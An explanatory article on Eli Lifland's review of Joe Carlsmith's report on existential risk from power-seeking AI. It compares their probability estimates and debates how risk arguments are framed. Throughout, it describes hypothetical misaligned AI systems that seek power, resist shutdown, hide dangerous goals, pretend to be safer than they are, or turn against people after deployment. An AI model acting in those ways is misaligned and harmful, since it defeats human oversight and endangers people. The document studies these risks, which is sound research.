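# Eli Lifland's review of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

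## What did Carlsmith's report argue, and how did Lifland come to review it?

In September 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland published a review of "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The report examines one scenario in which people build AI systems with objectives nobody intended, the systems seek power because it helps them achieve those objectives, and humanity permanently loses control of its future. Carlsmith broke this scenario into six steps, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get a chance of about 5% by 2070. Lifland used the same six steps and got 30%.

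Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI risk, as part of the Worldview Investigations project. He announced the draft on 28 April 2021 in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, describing its contents as his own "rough, unstable" views and not those of his employer. A version appeared on the preprint server arXiv in June 2022. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, as well as a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control over it.

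### APS systems and misaligned power-seeking

Carlsmith frames his argument around APS systems rather than "AGI" or "superintelligence". An APS system is an AI with three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. The second is agentic planning, which means it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. The third is strategic awareness, which means its model represents with reasonable accuracy what would result from gaining or keeping power over humans. For example, it could predict about as well as a person could what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use that prediction in its plans.

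The Go-playing program AlphaGo has the second property without the third. Carlsmith counts it as a planner, but its model of the world covers only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not a planner in his sense unless it writes the plan to advance an objective it has. He deliberately set a fairly low bar for advanced capability, and he warns that some systems that clear it might not be very threatening, even in large numbers.

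Carlsmith argues that an APS system becomes dangerous when it is misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its designers did not intend because of a problem with its objectives. A trading program that loses money by misjudging a share price is not misaligned in this sense, because it was still pursuing the objective its owners intended. Not every misaligned system threatens the species. Carlsmith imagines an AI in charge of an electrical grid which, during certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should serve. That could do a lot of harm in the second town without harming the long-term future. But if the same system hacked into extra computers to improve its calculations, or resisted efforts to take the grid away from it, it would be PS-misaligned ("PS" for power-seeking), meaning that problems with its objectives led it to seek power in ways its designers did not intend.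 Carlsmith thinks misaligned APS systems would tend to seek power by default, since power is useful for nearly any objective, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

He also distinguishes two standards of safety. A fully PS-aligned system would never seek power in unintended ways on any physically possible input, while a practically PS-aligned system only has to avoid doing so on the inputs it actually receives. His argument uses the second standard, which developers can make easier to meet by limiting a system's capabilities or controlling its environment.

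### Six premises and one product

The short names in the table come from the questionnaire that Open Philanthropy sent to reviewers. The last column gives the running product of Carlsmith's figures.

| Premise | What it claims will be true by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | It is possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
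| 3. Alignment Difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned than to build PS-misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. High-Impact Failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
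| 6. Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each figure in the third column is a premise probability, meaning the probability of that step on the assumption that all earlier steps are true. This is what makes it legitimate to multiply them. In symbols, with the bar standing for "given":

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5)

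The steps don't have to be independent for the rule to work, because the conditional probabilities already account for any dependence between them. But whoever supplies those probabilities must estimate each one as if the earlier steps had already happened. Carlsmith's figures put the chance that AI does a trillion dollars of damage along this path at 13.5%. His 65% for High-Impact Failures applies only in a world that already contains APS systems, strong reasons to build them, and a serious alignment problem hidden by attractive products. Carlsmith lists the difficulty of fully imagining such a world among the weaknesses of the method.

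Carlsmith justifies some of his six numbers in much more depth than others. For Timelines, he relied on forecasts by Open Philanthropy colleagues and on expert opinion, and did little new work. For Incentives, he relied mostly on the usefulness of planning and strategic awareness, though he allowed that collections of specialised systems might do the same tasks instead. He uses "incentive" broadly, so that if a firm can build only flammable tables, and people will buy tables, the firm has an incentive to build flammable tables.

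Carlsmith had the most trouble with Alignment Difficulty. He expected full PS-alignment to be very hard, but was much less sure how hard practical PS-alignment would be, or how often a dangerous system would still look attractive enough to deploy. A system might look attractive because it pretends to be safer than it is. Carlsmith thought this possible, but called it "a fairly specific behavior" that developers would probably be looking for.

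The trillion-dollar threshold in the fourth premise is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. In assessing this premise, Carlsmith weighed his pessimism about careless developers and international coordination against the likelihood of warning shots, smaller AI failures that alert people in time to prevent a larger one. He put disempowerment at 40% because a trillion dollars of damage is still very far from the loss of everything. At least one reviewer, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, was puzzled about what would count as disempowerment. Carlsmith replied in Garfinkel's copy of the questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that he mostly had in mind outcomes close to mass killing or persecution by an AI government, but would also include cases in which AI systems simply deprive people of the resources and opportunities to pursue their ends. He gave the last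 premise 95% and admitted he had not thought about it very much.

Carlsmith wanted readers to treat the product of his six probabilities as tentative. It leaves out catastrophes that reach the same end without going through all six steps, for which he would have added a percentage point or two. It also leaves out deliberate misuse of AI by people. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40% (the low end is 0.1% in the questionnaire), and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. As a check, he rebuilt the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. That gives 4.6%, which is only somewhat reassuring because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

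In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his estimate to more than 10%. He published no new numbers for the individual premises, so readers can't tell from the report which ones he had revised. Any premise-by-premise comparison with Lifland therefore has to use the 2021 figures, which Carlsmith no longer fully held when Lifland's review came out. At that point Lifland's overall estimate was 30% and Carlsmith's was more than 10%.

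### The questionnaire and the reviewers

Open Philanthropy had meanwhile been collecting outside opinions using a standard form. Reviewers said whether the report's project made sense, summarised the argument in their own words, and then answered questions on each section. For each premise, they said whether the discussion was persuasive and gave a rough probability. At the end, they gave an overall estimate and said whether their answers could be published, with or without their name. Carlsmith replied in the documents, and many of his replies run to several paragraphs.

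Open Philanthropy acknowledged in the form that the premises were imprecise, but asked for rough probabilities because it found even these better than words like "plausible" or "significant risk". A footnote explained that giving an event a probability below 10% could mean preferring a $10,000 bet on one face of a ten-sided die to the same bet on the event. Reviewers read the report first, including Carlsmith's probabilities, and the form repeated all six before asking for an overall figure. This probably pulled their estimates somewhat towards his, though it did not stop reviewers from giving numbers that differed from his by large factors.

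The first reviews date from the summer after the draft. Leopold Aschenbrenner's copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) is dated 10 August and describes his views as of about July. A commenter asked about the choice of reviewers, especially the lack of mainstream machine-learning researchers. Carlsmith replied that Open Philanthropy had approached a few people because it expected them to disagree with the report, in one direction or the other, and wanted the best objections. It had sought out others to learn how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. A few more had answered a note to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and the rest had been found in various other ways. Carlsmith said he would like to see more reviews from machine-learning researchers, but that this "wasn't our priority here". Choosing reviewers this way was good for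 finding objections, but the average of their views is weak evidence of what AI researchers, or anybody else, believed at the time.

### Lifland's preparation

Lifland came to the subject from competitive forecasting. He and two others, Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere, started Samotsvety, a group that meets weekly to argue over probabilities. He also wrote a blog called Foxy Scout. As of early 2024, Samotsvety's *Team achievements* page ranked him first of all time on INFER, a forecasting platform formerly called CSET-Foretell. On another platform, Good Judgment Open, his Brier score (a measure of squared error, where lower is better) was 0.23 against a median of 0.301. These results are strong, but they come from questions that resolve soon enough to be scored, so they are weaker evidence about a chain of events running to 2070. He later joined the AI Futures Project, and Lawfare's *Eli Lifland*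 page lists him as a researcher there.

Lifland described how the review came about in an interview with Ozzie Gooen, who runs a research institute on forecasting. He had worked as an engineer at Ought, where some of his work touched on AI safety, and then founded a forecasting start-up, Sage. After leaving Sage, he wrote himself a document titled "Experiment: Becoming an AI Thinker" to test whether he was suited to the field. He first planned to study a set of debates between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, and various opponents, but Yagudin suggested Carlsmith's report instead.

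The two read it a section at a time, wrote up their thoughts, and met three or four times a week to discuss them for about an hour and a half. They did this for around six weeks, which by Lifland's figures comes to some 30 hours of conversation about the report alone. They then read the published reviews and, wherever a reviewer disagreed with Carlsmith, asked who had the better evidence. The whole exercise lasted at least two months. The three reviews Lifland found most helpful were by Garfinkel; Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who would later lead the AI Futures Project. Garfinkel thought the risk was far smaller than Carlsmith did, while the other two thought it was far larger. Lifland therefore worked through serious criticism from both sides before settling on his own numbers, which most of the earlier reviewers had no chance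 to do.

Lifland told Gooen that the final number "is often not of much value". He valued Carlsmith's report because other people could build on its structure even where they disagreed with the report, as he did with its framing.

### Publication

The review is a Google document that follows Open Philanthropy's questionnaire. On 30 September 2022, Lifland linked to it from LessWrong, a discussion site with a large AI-safety readership, and from the EA Forum, a similar site for the effective altruism movement. The EA Forum post reproduces two excerpts, one with his complaint about the report's framing and the other with his overall probability. The first excerpt includes Carlsmith's reply to the complaint, and in it Lifland thanks him for talking one point over, so the two had discussed the review before it was public. Carlsmith added Lifland's review to his own list of reviews on 14 October.

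The review probably did not appear on the blog Foxy Scout. Lifland's LessWrong profile, under the name elifland, links to the Google document for the review, whereas several of his other posts from those years link to the blog. The profile is not conclusive, because it also lacks a blog link for Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts of 9 September 2022, which Samotsvety records as having been posted on Foxy Scout. There is no similar notice for the review.

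## How did Lifland estimate each premise, and where did he differ from Carlsmith?

Lifland gave the same probability as Carlsmith for the first and last premises, and a higher one for each of the four in between. The two calculations are:

Lifland: 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.300

Carlsmith: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

The table follows both products step by step. The ratio is Lifland's probability divided by Carlsmith's.

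| Premise | Lifland | Product so far | Carlsmith | Product so far | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 1 | 0% |
| 2. Incentives | 90% | 58.5% | 80% | 52% | 1.13 | 7% |
| 3. Alignment Difficulty | 75% | 43.9% | 40% | 20.8% | 1.88 | 36% |
| 4. High-Impact Failures | 90% | 39.5% | 65% | 13.5% | 1.38 | 18% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 80% | 31.6% | 40% | 5.4% | 2 | 39% |
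| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 30.0% | 95% | 5.1% | 1 | 0% |

The ratios multiply to 5.84, so Lifland's result is nearly six times Carlsmith's. Each share in the last column is the logarithm of that premise's ratio divided by the logarithm of 5.84. Disempowerment and Alignment Difficulty together account for about three quarters of the gap.

In percentage points, how much each premise contributes to the gap between the two estimates depends on the order in which the numbers are changed. If Carlsmith had adopted only Lifland's 80% for Disempowerment, his result would have risen about five points, from 5.1% to 10.3%. If he had already adopted Lifland's other numbers, the same change would have added fifteen points. On a logarithmic scale, the change accounts for 39% of the gap in either case.

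The ratios understate how far apart Lifland and Carlsmith were on High-Impact Failures. A probability can't exceed 100%, so even a large change of opinion can't multiply Carlsmith's 65% by much. Lifland's 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and Carlsmith's 65% is a little under 2 to 1, so their odds differ by a factor of almost five. On Alignment Difficulty, their odds differ by a factor of four and a half. They therefore disagreed about equally on the two premises, although Alignment Difficulty contributes twice as much to the gap.

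In the excerpt from his review on the EA Forum, Lifland gives the six numbers without a reason for each. He had explained a very similar set four weeks earlier in *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), his review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. There he estimated the risk by 2100 instead of 2070. He put Timelines at 80% and Incentives at 85%, which gave an overall risk of about 35%. His other four numbers were the same as in the review of Carlsmith, so the reasons he gave for them probably apply to both.

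### Timelines and Incentives

Carlsmith invited readers with different forecasts to replace his 65% for Timelines with their own number. This changes Lifland's and Carlsmith's final estimates by the same factor. A reader who is certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 gets 46% from Lifland's remaining numbers and 8% from Carlsmith's. This assumes that the probabilities of the later premises don't change, but they might if the systems arrive early and leave less time for safety research.

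Lifland's argument for 80% by 2100 was about transformative AI (roughly, AI that remakes the economy), which he thought was about as likely as APS systems. He relied partly on a report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who estimated how much computation such AI would need by comparing it with biological processes. She gave a 50% chance by 2100 even assuming developers had to match all the computation done by animals over evolutionary history. Lifland treated that 50% as a soft lower bound. He also expected AI tools to speed up AI research.

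Carlsmith gave Incentives 80%, mainly because he thought planning and strategic awareness would be useful, and partly because they might appear as by-products of making systems more sophisticated. Most of the remaining 20% came from distrust of his own intuition that certain tasks obviously require a system with these abilities. Lifland was more confident because more general systems, and those closer to APS, had so far been more effective, and he expected that advantage to grow.

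Lifland also praised Kokotajlo's discussion of this premise. Kokotajlo compared Carlsmith to somebody in 1960 who refuses to go above 90% on whether computers will be militarily useful, because people had argued over battleships and aircraft carriers and the future is hard to predict. Kokotajlo thought the question about carriers had been hard but the one about computers was easy. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, because Carlsmith's premise fails only if systems without planning and strategic awareness are "basically the only game in town". A few important jobs that needed an APS system could be enough to make the premise true. Still, the difference between 80% and 90% has little effect on the result, and Lifland's figure had been 85% a few weeks before.

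According to Carlsmith's summary of the review, Lifland wanted a clearer account of strategic awareness. In the book review, Lifland describes a strategically aware system as one whose plans rest on models of the world "good enough to overpower humans". Carlsmith's definition requires only a reasonably accurate grasp of what power would bring, so a system could meet it and correctly conclude that it would lose to humans. Lifland may have been writing loosely, but read literally, his version makes APS systems harder to build and far more dangerous once they exist. A reader who adopts it should lower their probability for the Timelines premise and raise it for Disempowerment. Two forecasters who agree about the world could therefore give different probabilities for these premises because they define strategic awareness differently.

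### Alignment Difficulty

The probability of this premise can go up because safe APS systems are hard to build, or because developers are easily tempted to deploy unsafe ones.

Carlsmith was unsure about both. He thought that by the time anyone could build APS systems, removing many of their power-seeking tendencies might not be "that hard". Training strongly against any power-seeking that developers could observe might help a lot, if they also kept realistic control over what the system could do after deployment. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems in advance, and liability, regulation and public backlash to make doubtful systems less tempting to deploy. But he also noted that a dangerous system could reach the market without deceiving anyone, if its owners overestimated their ability to control it or knowingly accepted the risk because a competitor would.

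Lifland's first reason for his 75% estimate was the difficulty of controlling an agent much more capable than oneself. He liked the analogy of a child who has to hire an adult to run a company and can't judge the candidates well. The progress of existing alignment methods gave him little hope. His biggest hope was to use AI systems short of the APS threshold to automate some of the alignment research, though he wasn't sure how much that would help.

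The analogy concerns only the difficulty of safety. For the temptation to deploy, Lifland drew on Soares, who had argued that a system may not have to look very good, because people under pressure will persuade themselves that it does. Soares cited the COVID-19 response as a guide to how competently the world would behave. His argument directly counters Carlsmith's optimism about testing, because tests can reveal a fault without stopping the people who want to release the product.

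Lifland said more about AI-assisted research, his main hope, in his conversation with Gooen, *Eli Lifland on Navigating the AI Alignment Landscape* (2023). He called it one of the field's biggest points of dispute. Some researchers think alignment research will simply consist of using AI systems to align stronger ones. Others, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this is dangerous and will never work, because people must first understand the principles of such minds for themselves. Lifland favoured deliberately producing advanced alignment failures in existing systems and then using AI to help solve them. He was tentatively pessimistic about interpretability, the attempt to read a system's goals from its internal workings, unless AI could help scale it up. He also said that there were "precisely zero good alignment benchmarks", which meant that nobody yet had a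 good way to measure the progress of AI-assisted alignment research.

Later work gives reasons to move the estimate in both directions. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* revisits several routes to misalignment two years after its author first assessed them. One was that pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text, might by itself produce a coherent misaligned agent. The author now considers this "increasingly unlikely", though it had already looked unlikely at the start of 2023, so the change is modest. Another route is reinforcement learning that rewards a system for its results on long tasks in the world. The author argues that enough of this training will select for misaligned agents, because gaining resources and power helps with such tasks, and had earlier given this route a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. Carlsmith had a similar worry about selecting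 systems by their measured performance without controlling their objectives. The more developers rely on such training, the more this argument supports an estimate higher than his.

The philosopher David Thorstad, who had also reviewed Carlsmith's report, argues in the opposite direction in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He accepts that AI systems will often have somewhat undesirable goals. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would hardly threaten humanity. The argument for catastrophe requires systems that give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that value some other goal enough to outweigh it.

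Thorstad doubts that the familiar laboratory examples show this. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys themselves, and in an environment full of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. He argues that such mistakes become less likely as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. He also told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked if it would give every human tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

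That exchange is good evidence that a language model can recognise a terrible plan when somebody describes it, but much weaker evidence of how a system would act after long training to achieve results. Thorstad himself notes that a system with dangerous goals would have reason to hide them. His distinction between slight and extreme misalignment is more useful. Lifland's reasons support the view that developers will fail to give systems exactly the goals they intend, but give less support to the view that the resulting goals will be bad enough to make a system seek dangerous amounts of power.

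### High-Impact Failures

Carlsmith thought that accepting the earlier premises raised the chance of a trillion-dollar failure "a lot", since developers would then probably be building dangerous systems that at least some people wanted to deploy. He still left a 35% chance that it would not happen, because the world might respond well to earlier warning shots, or the systems might have limited abilities or short-term objectives. He also thought companies and governments would have strong reasons to prevent such damaging mistakes.

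Lifland gave only a 10% chance that deployed misaligned systems would not cause large failures. He argued that these systems would not fail independently. If alignment is hard for one developer, it is probably hard for others too, so the deployment of one misaligned system suggests that many more will follow. Developers might be careful at first, but the systems would become more numerous and more capable, and he wrote that large failures "feel inevitable".

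Lifland's point about correlation is sound, and it answers the objection that a maker could recall a single faulty product. But his explanation assumes that misaligned systems are already being deployed, which the first three premises don't establish. The probability for High-Impact Failures also has to account for the possibility that developers recognise the danger and hold back. Lifland could plausibly reply that some won't, and that a few reckless developers are enough. Carlsmith also expected the less responsible developers to go first. That reply still depends on a judgment about how people would behave, which can't be inferred from the correlation between technical failures.

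### Disempowerment and Catastrophe

Carlsmith's 40% for Disempowerment reflects his view that society can learn from harmful failures. He imagined AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, followed by product recalls, new laws, international agreements and perhaps bans that would have seemed impossible before. As precedents, he noted that nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, that fewer countries had acquired nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and that people have refrained from cloning humans.

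He also described how this process could break down. Capabilities might advance too fast for anyone to learn from the failures. Safer methods might be so expensive, or reduce performance so much, that careful developers fell behind careless ones. A misaligned system might behave well for years after deployment, then turn against people once other failures had weakened them. If no one had solved the underlying technical problem, the failures could keep getting worse even though everyone could see them.

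Lifland put the chance of disempowerment at 80%, double Carlsmith's estimate. He thought only systems within a narrow range of ability could cause a trillion dollars of damage without being able to disempower humanity. Soares had made the same argument, and had also doubted that warning shots would much improve the world's response. Lifland still had some hope that a huge warning shot would make people take the risk seriously, or that killing everyone would turn out to be very hard.

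Carlsmith's and Lifland's estimates imply almost the same probability of a disaster from which humanity recovers. Carlsmith's put the chance of damage reaching a trillion dollars without leading to disempowerment at 8.1% (13.5% × 60%), and Lifland's put it at 7.9% (39.5% × 20%). Carlsmith therefore considered recovery more likely than disempowerment, which he put at 5.4%, while Lifland considered disempowerment four times as likely as recovery.

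The narrow-range argument works best if one system causes all the damage. Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold applies to the combined damage from all misaligned power-seeking systems, so a thousand systems that each did a billion dollars of damage would also reach it, even if none of them was close to being able to take over the world. If the damage is likely to accumulate this way, rather than in a single sudden disaster, there is more room for correction than Lifland's 80% suggests.

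The argument also barely addresses motive. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent would pursue power, and that it would pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith had allowed for something similar, suggesting that developers might remove a system's willingness to harm people directly while leaving it inclined to seek power in milder ways. In either case, a system could be able to disempower humanity and still stop well short of doing so. Thorstad shows that the common arguments fail to rule this out, which is a reason for an estimate below 80%, but he doesn't show that most systems would behave so moderately.

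Lifland and Carlsmith both assigned 95% to the Catastrophe premise. Carlsmith doubted that intelligent systems would adopt good objectives just because they were right. Lifland similarly argued that there are many possible values and that a future optimised for most of them would be worth almost nothing by human standards. Raising this premise to 100% would increase Lifland's overall estimate to only 31.6% and Carlsmith's to only 5.4%.

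### Catastrophes outside the six premises

Lifland objected that the premises miss some routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's summary gives the example of people deploying systems that are not even superficially attractive to deploy. Alignment Difficulty requires dangerous systems to be at least superficially attractive, so deploying unattractive ones could cause a catastrophe even if that premise were false, and the 30% estimate would not include it.

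Carlsmith had conceded the point in a footnote. He noted that someone might deploy an unattractive system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive, and that systems that don't meet the APS definition might also seek power. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases, which puts his total for misaligned power-seeking at about 6–7%.

Lifland's wider estimate, for any existential catastrophe that comes about through AI, was 35–40%, five to ten points above his main figure. It covers much more than Carlsmith's addition. Besides misaligned systems that take a different route, it includes people who use AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose, such as a terrorist group or government that develops a biological weapon. It would also include what Lifland called structural catastrophes, in which incentives acting on many people and systems slowly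 lead to a disaster that nobody can trace to one decision. He gave no breakdown of the extra points. In a note to the Samotsvety (2022) forecasts, published three weeks before the review, he called AI catastrophes other than misaligned takeover "non-negligible" but still gave takeover most of the weight.

He was unsure of all these numbers. In the book review, he wrote that further reflection could move his 35% estimate for takeover this century to anywhere between 10% and 90%. In his conversation with Gooen, published in February 2023, he said he might now put the risk from misalignment alone at 35% or 40% by 2070. He did not say which of his estimates for the premises had changed.

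## Does asking how to avoid catastrophe make the risk look too small?

Lifland objected mainly to the report's central question rather than to any single premise. The six premises describe a route to catastrophe, so a reader who doubts any one of them has a reason to expect things to go well. Lifland thought this led readers, reviewers and Carlsmith to give low estimates of the risk. He wanted people to also ask how likely the world is to reach a stable state in which nobody will deploy an AI system that disempowers humanity.

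### Win conditions

Lifland borrowed the term "win condition" from strategy board games, where players often aim for a position, such as holding a strong set of cards, that makes them feel fairly sure of winning before the game ends. In his ultimate goal state for AI, aligned APS systems fill the universe with value, and a misaligned one has almost no chance of appearing and ruining this.

He also suggested looking for intermediate states that are fairly stable. In his example, the major developers agree to slow AI scaling, and aligned systems below the APS threshold help stop dangerous ones from appearing. Meanwhile, researchers do a lot of alignment work, using those weaker systems or whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer).

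Lifland granted that Carlsmith's framing "should technically be fine". The chance of a catastrophe and the chance of avoiding one add up to 100%, so it shouldn't matter which a person estimates first. But he claimed that people make different mistakes depending on which they start with.

The 2070 deadline complicates the comparison because the world could reach 2070 with neither a catastrophe nor a win condition. For instance, it might not yet be possible to build APS systems, a case to which Lifland and Carlsmith both gave a 35% chance. Carlsmith's calculation counts those worlds as safe, while a forecaster looking for win conditions would call them undecided. Someone who switches to Lifland's question and gets a gloomier answer may therefore be answering a slightly different question without correcting any bias.

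### Many developers and modest numbers

Lifland gave two reasons to expect a bias. One is that readers find it hard to keep the number of developers in mind. The premises prompt them to imagine a particular system, or group of systems, and ask whether it would disempower humanity. But the world is safe only if no developer's system does so.

Suppose twenty developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that causes a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who pictured one typical developer would estimate the risk at 5%.

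Real developers' risks would not be independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that alignment is hard. If it is, each developer has a 50% chance of disaster, and if it isn't, none of them has any risk. Each developer's overall risk is still 5%, but the chance of at least one disaster is now only about 10%. The number of developers therefore matters most when they differ in skill or caution. However, Lifland's own case for High-Impact Failures relied on developers' failures being correlated.

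Carlsmith addresses this issue in a section on the number of actors, where he argues that some will be overconfident or unusually tolerant of risk even if most are careful. His Disempowerment premise also covers the combined effect of all misaligned systems, so readers who estimate its probability as written have already counted every developer. One anonymous reviewer expected fewer developers than Carlsmith's comparison with climate change suggests, because far more actors can emit carbon than could build an APS system. Lifland may still be right about how readers make the estimate in practice, but he offered no measurement of this.

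His other reason, which he credited to Nate Soares, is that people avoid giving very high probabilities because doing so feels overconfident. If it is very hard to reach a state in which no new developer can build a dangerous system, some premises may deserve probabilities close to 100%. Understating the probability of each premise can greatly lower the final estimate. For example, six premises at 95% multiply to 74%, while six at 80% multiply to 26%, so a reader who believes the first set but writes down the second cuts the estimate by almost two thirds. Carlsmith had also listed this danger in his report, along with the opposite one, that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things must go a certain way for its conclusion to hold.

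### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares had made a broader version of this criticism in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He accused Carlsmith of the multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged error of splitting an event into many steps, giving each too low a probability, and so underestimating the probability of the whole event. In the standard example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed the stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and concluded that he very probably wouldn't win it.

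Soares argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it came mostly from the method. Four of Carlsmith's six numbers fall between 40% and 65%, as this theory predicts, but someone who was simply unsure about those four premises would have given similar numbers.

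Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the fallacy, divides it into three mistakes. People choose middling probabilities, they forget that an event can happen without all the listed steps, and they don't change their minds enough when they suppose that the earlier steps have come true. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out these mistakes in a later dispute over a similar calculation.

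Failing to update on earlier steps can cause the largest error. For example, a forecaster might think the world is equally likely to be fragile, so that each of five steps has a 95% chance, or robust, so that each has a 20% chance. Each step initially looks 57.5% likely, and multiplying the five probabilities gives 6%. But if the first step comes true, the world is probably fragile, and the probability of the second should rise to 82%. If each step continues to come true, the next three probabilities should be 92%, 94% and 95%. Multiplying 57.5% by these four updated probabilities gives a 39% chance that all five steps come true. The forecaster's beliefs are the same in both calculations, and the first is wrong only because it doesn't condition on earlier steps.

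Carlsmith's reviewers seem to have general outlooks of this kind. Those who gave a high probability for one premise tended to give high probabilities for others, and 13 of the 15 pairwise correlations between premises are positive. This is weak evidence because there were only about a dozen reviewers, and it can't show whether any of them conditioned badly.

Carlsmith replied to Soares that some arguments do need many things to happen, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He thought a good breakdown has as many steps as the argument does, and makes any underlying cause that links those steps a separate premise. For AI, he considered three steps close to the minimum: the systems arrive, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. He also doubted that routes outside his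 premises made up even half of the risk from misaligned power-seeking.

Carlsmith did concede a point about correlation. He told Soares that he had been thinking of revising his probability for Disempowerment, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might overlap more than he had allowed. This may have contributed to his higher overall estimate in May 2022, though he didn't say so.

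### Survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right

Soares's argument about framing is close to Lifland's. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model of risk conjunctive if catastrophe requires several conditions all to hold, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. It gives Carlsmith as the example of a conjunctive model and Soares as the example of a disjunctive one.

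In a conjunctive model of catastrophe, one false premise is enough for humanity to survive. To guard against framing effects, Carlsmith had restated his argument as a list of ways in which humanity might be fine, and got a 95% chance that it would be. This did not reassure Soares, because the restated version needs only one item on the list to be true. If each of the six items gets a probability of around 50%, the chance of survival is pushed up towards 63 in 64, which matches the original argument's push towards a 1 in 64 chance of catastrophe.

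Soares proposed a list of conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive. To reach 2070 alive, humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to 22.5%. Soares said these were not his own numbers. He used them to show that a cautious person could get a 22.5% chance of survival this way, and a 5% chance of catastrophe by multiplying the conditions for catastrophe instead. The two results should add up to 100%, but they add up to 27.5%, so at least one must be badly wrong. Soares wanted forecasters to do both calculations and reconcile them, as did Lifland.

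Carlsmith found the example helpful, but noted that the 22.5% holds only if survival requires all three conditions. He thought there was some chance of surviving without one of them. For example, a research community that isn't very competent might still solve an easy problem.

The survival list can also exaggerate risk. Harms imagines a person who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years. Each estimate looks optimistic, but together they imply a 63% chance of catastrophe. Harms uses the example to criticize careless reasoning in stages, and it applies to Lifland's framing as much as to Carlsmith's. A forecaster who lists everything needed for a win condition, and gives each item a modest probability, will conclude that winning is unlikely. Doing both calculations helps because their errors push the estimate in opposite directions.

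### Carlsmith's reply to Lifland

Carlsmith replied that asking about the chance of a nearly optimal future is too broad. A forecaster would have to consider misuse of aligned AI, mediocre futures without any obvious catastrophe, and existential risks unrelated to AI, all of which lay outside his report. He agreed, though, that it matters how likely the world is to reach a state in which no actor will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. He also agreed that the report could have made clearer that safety requires such a state.

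Lifland granted that Carlsmith's framing has some advantages. He also conceded that his own framing might make the project harder and that non-AI risks were out of scope. But he said one can still ask which states are stable enough to avoid an obvious catastrophe without asking whether they are anywhere near optimal.

Narrowing the question this way answers Carlsmith's objection, because a world in which a few governments tightly control AI development might be mediocre but still stable. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about emphasis, since Carlsmith accepted that the stable state was necessary and Lifland accepted that it need not be a good one. Neither estimated the probability of reaching it.

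Lifland wrote that he or Samotsvety might publish forecasts using the win-state framing within a few months, which would probably help clarify his suggestion. Neither appears to have done so, which means nobody can check whether that framing would have led him to a different estimate.

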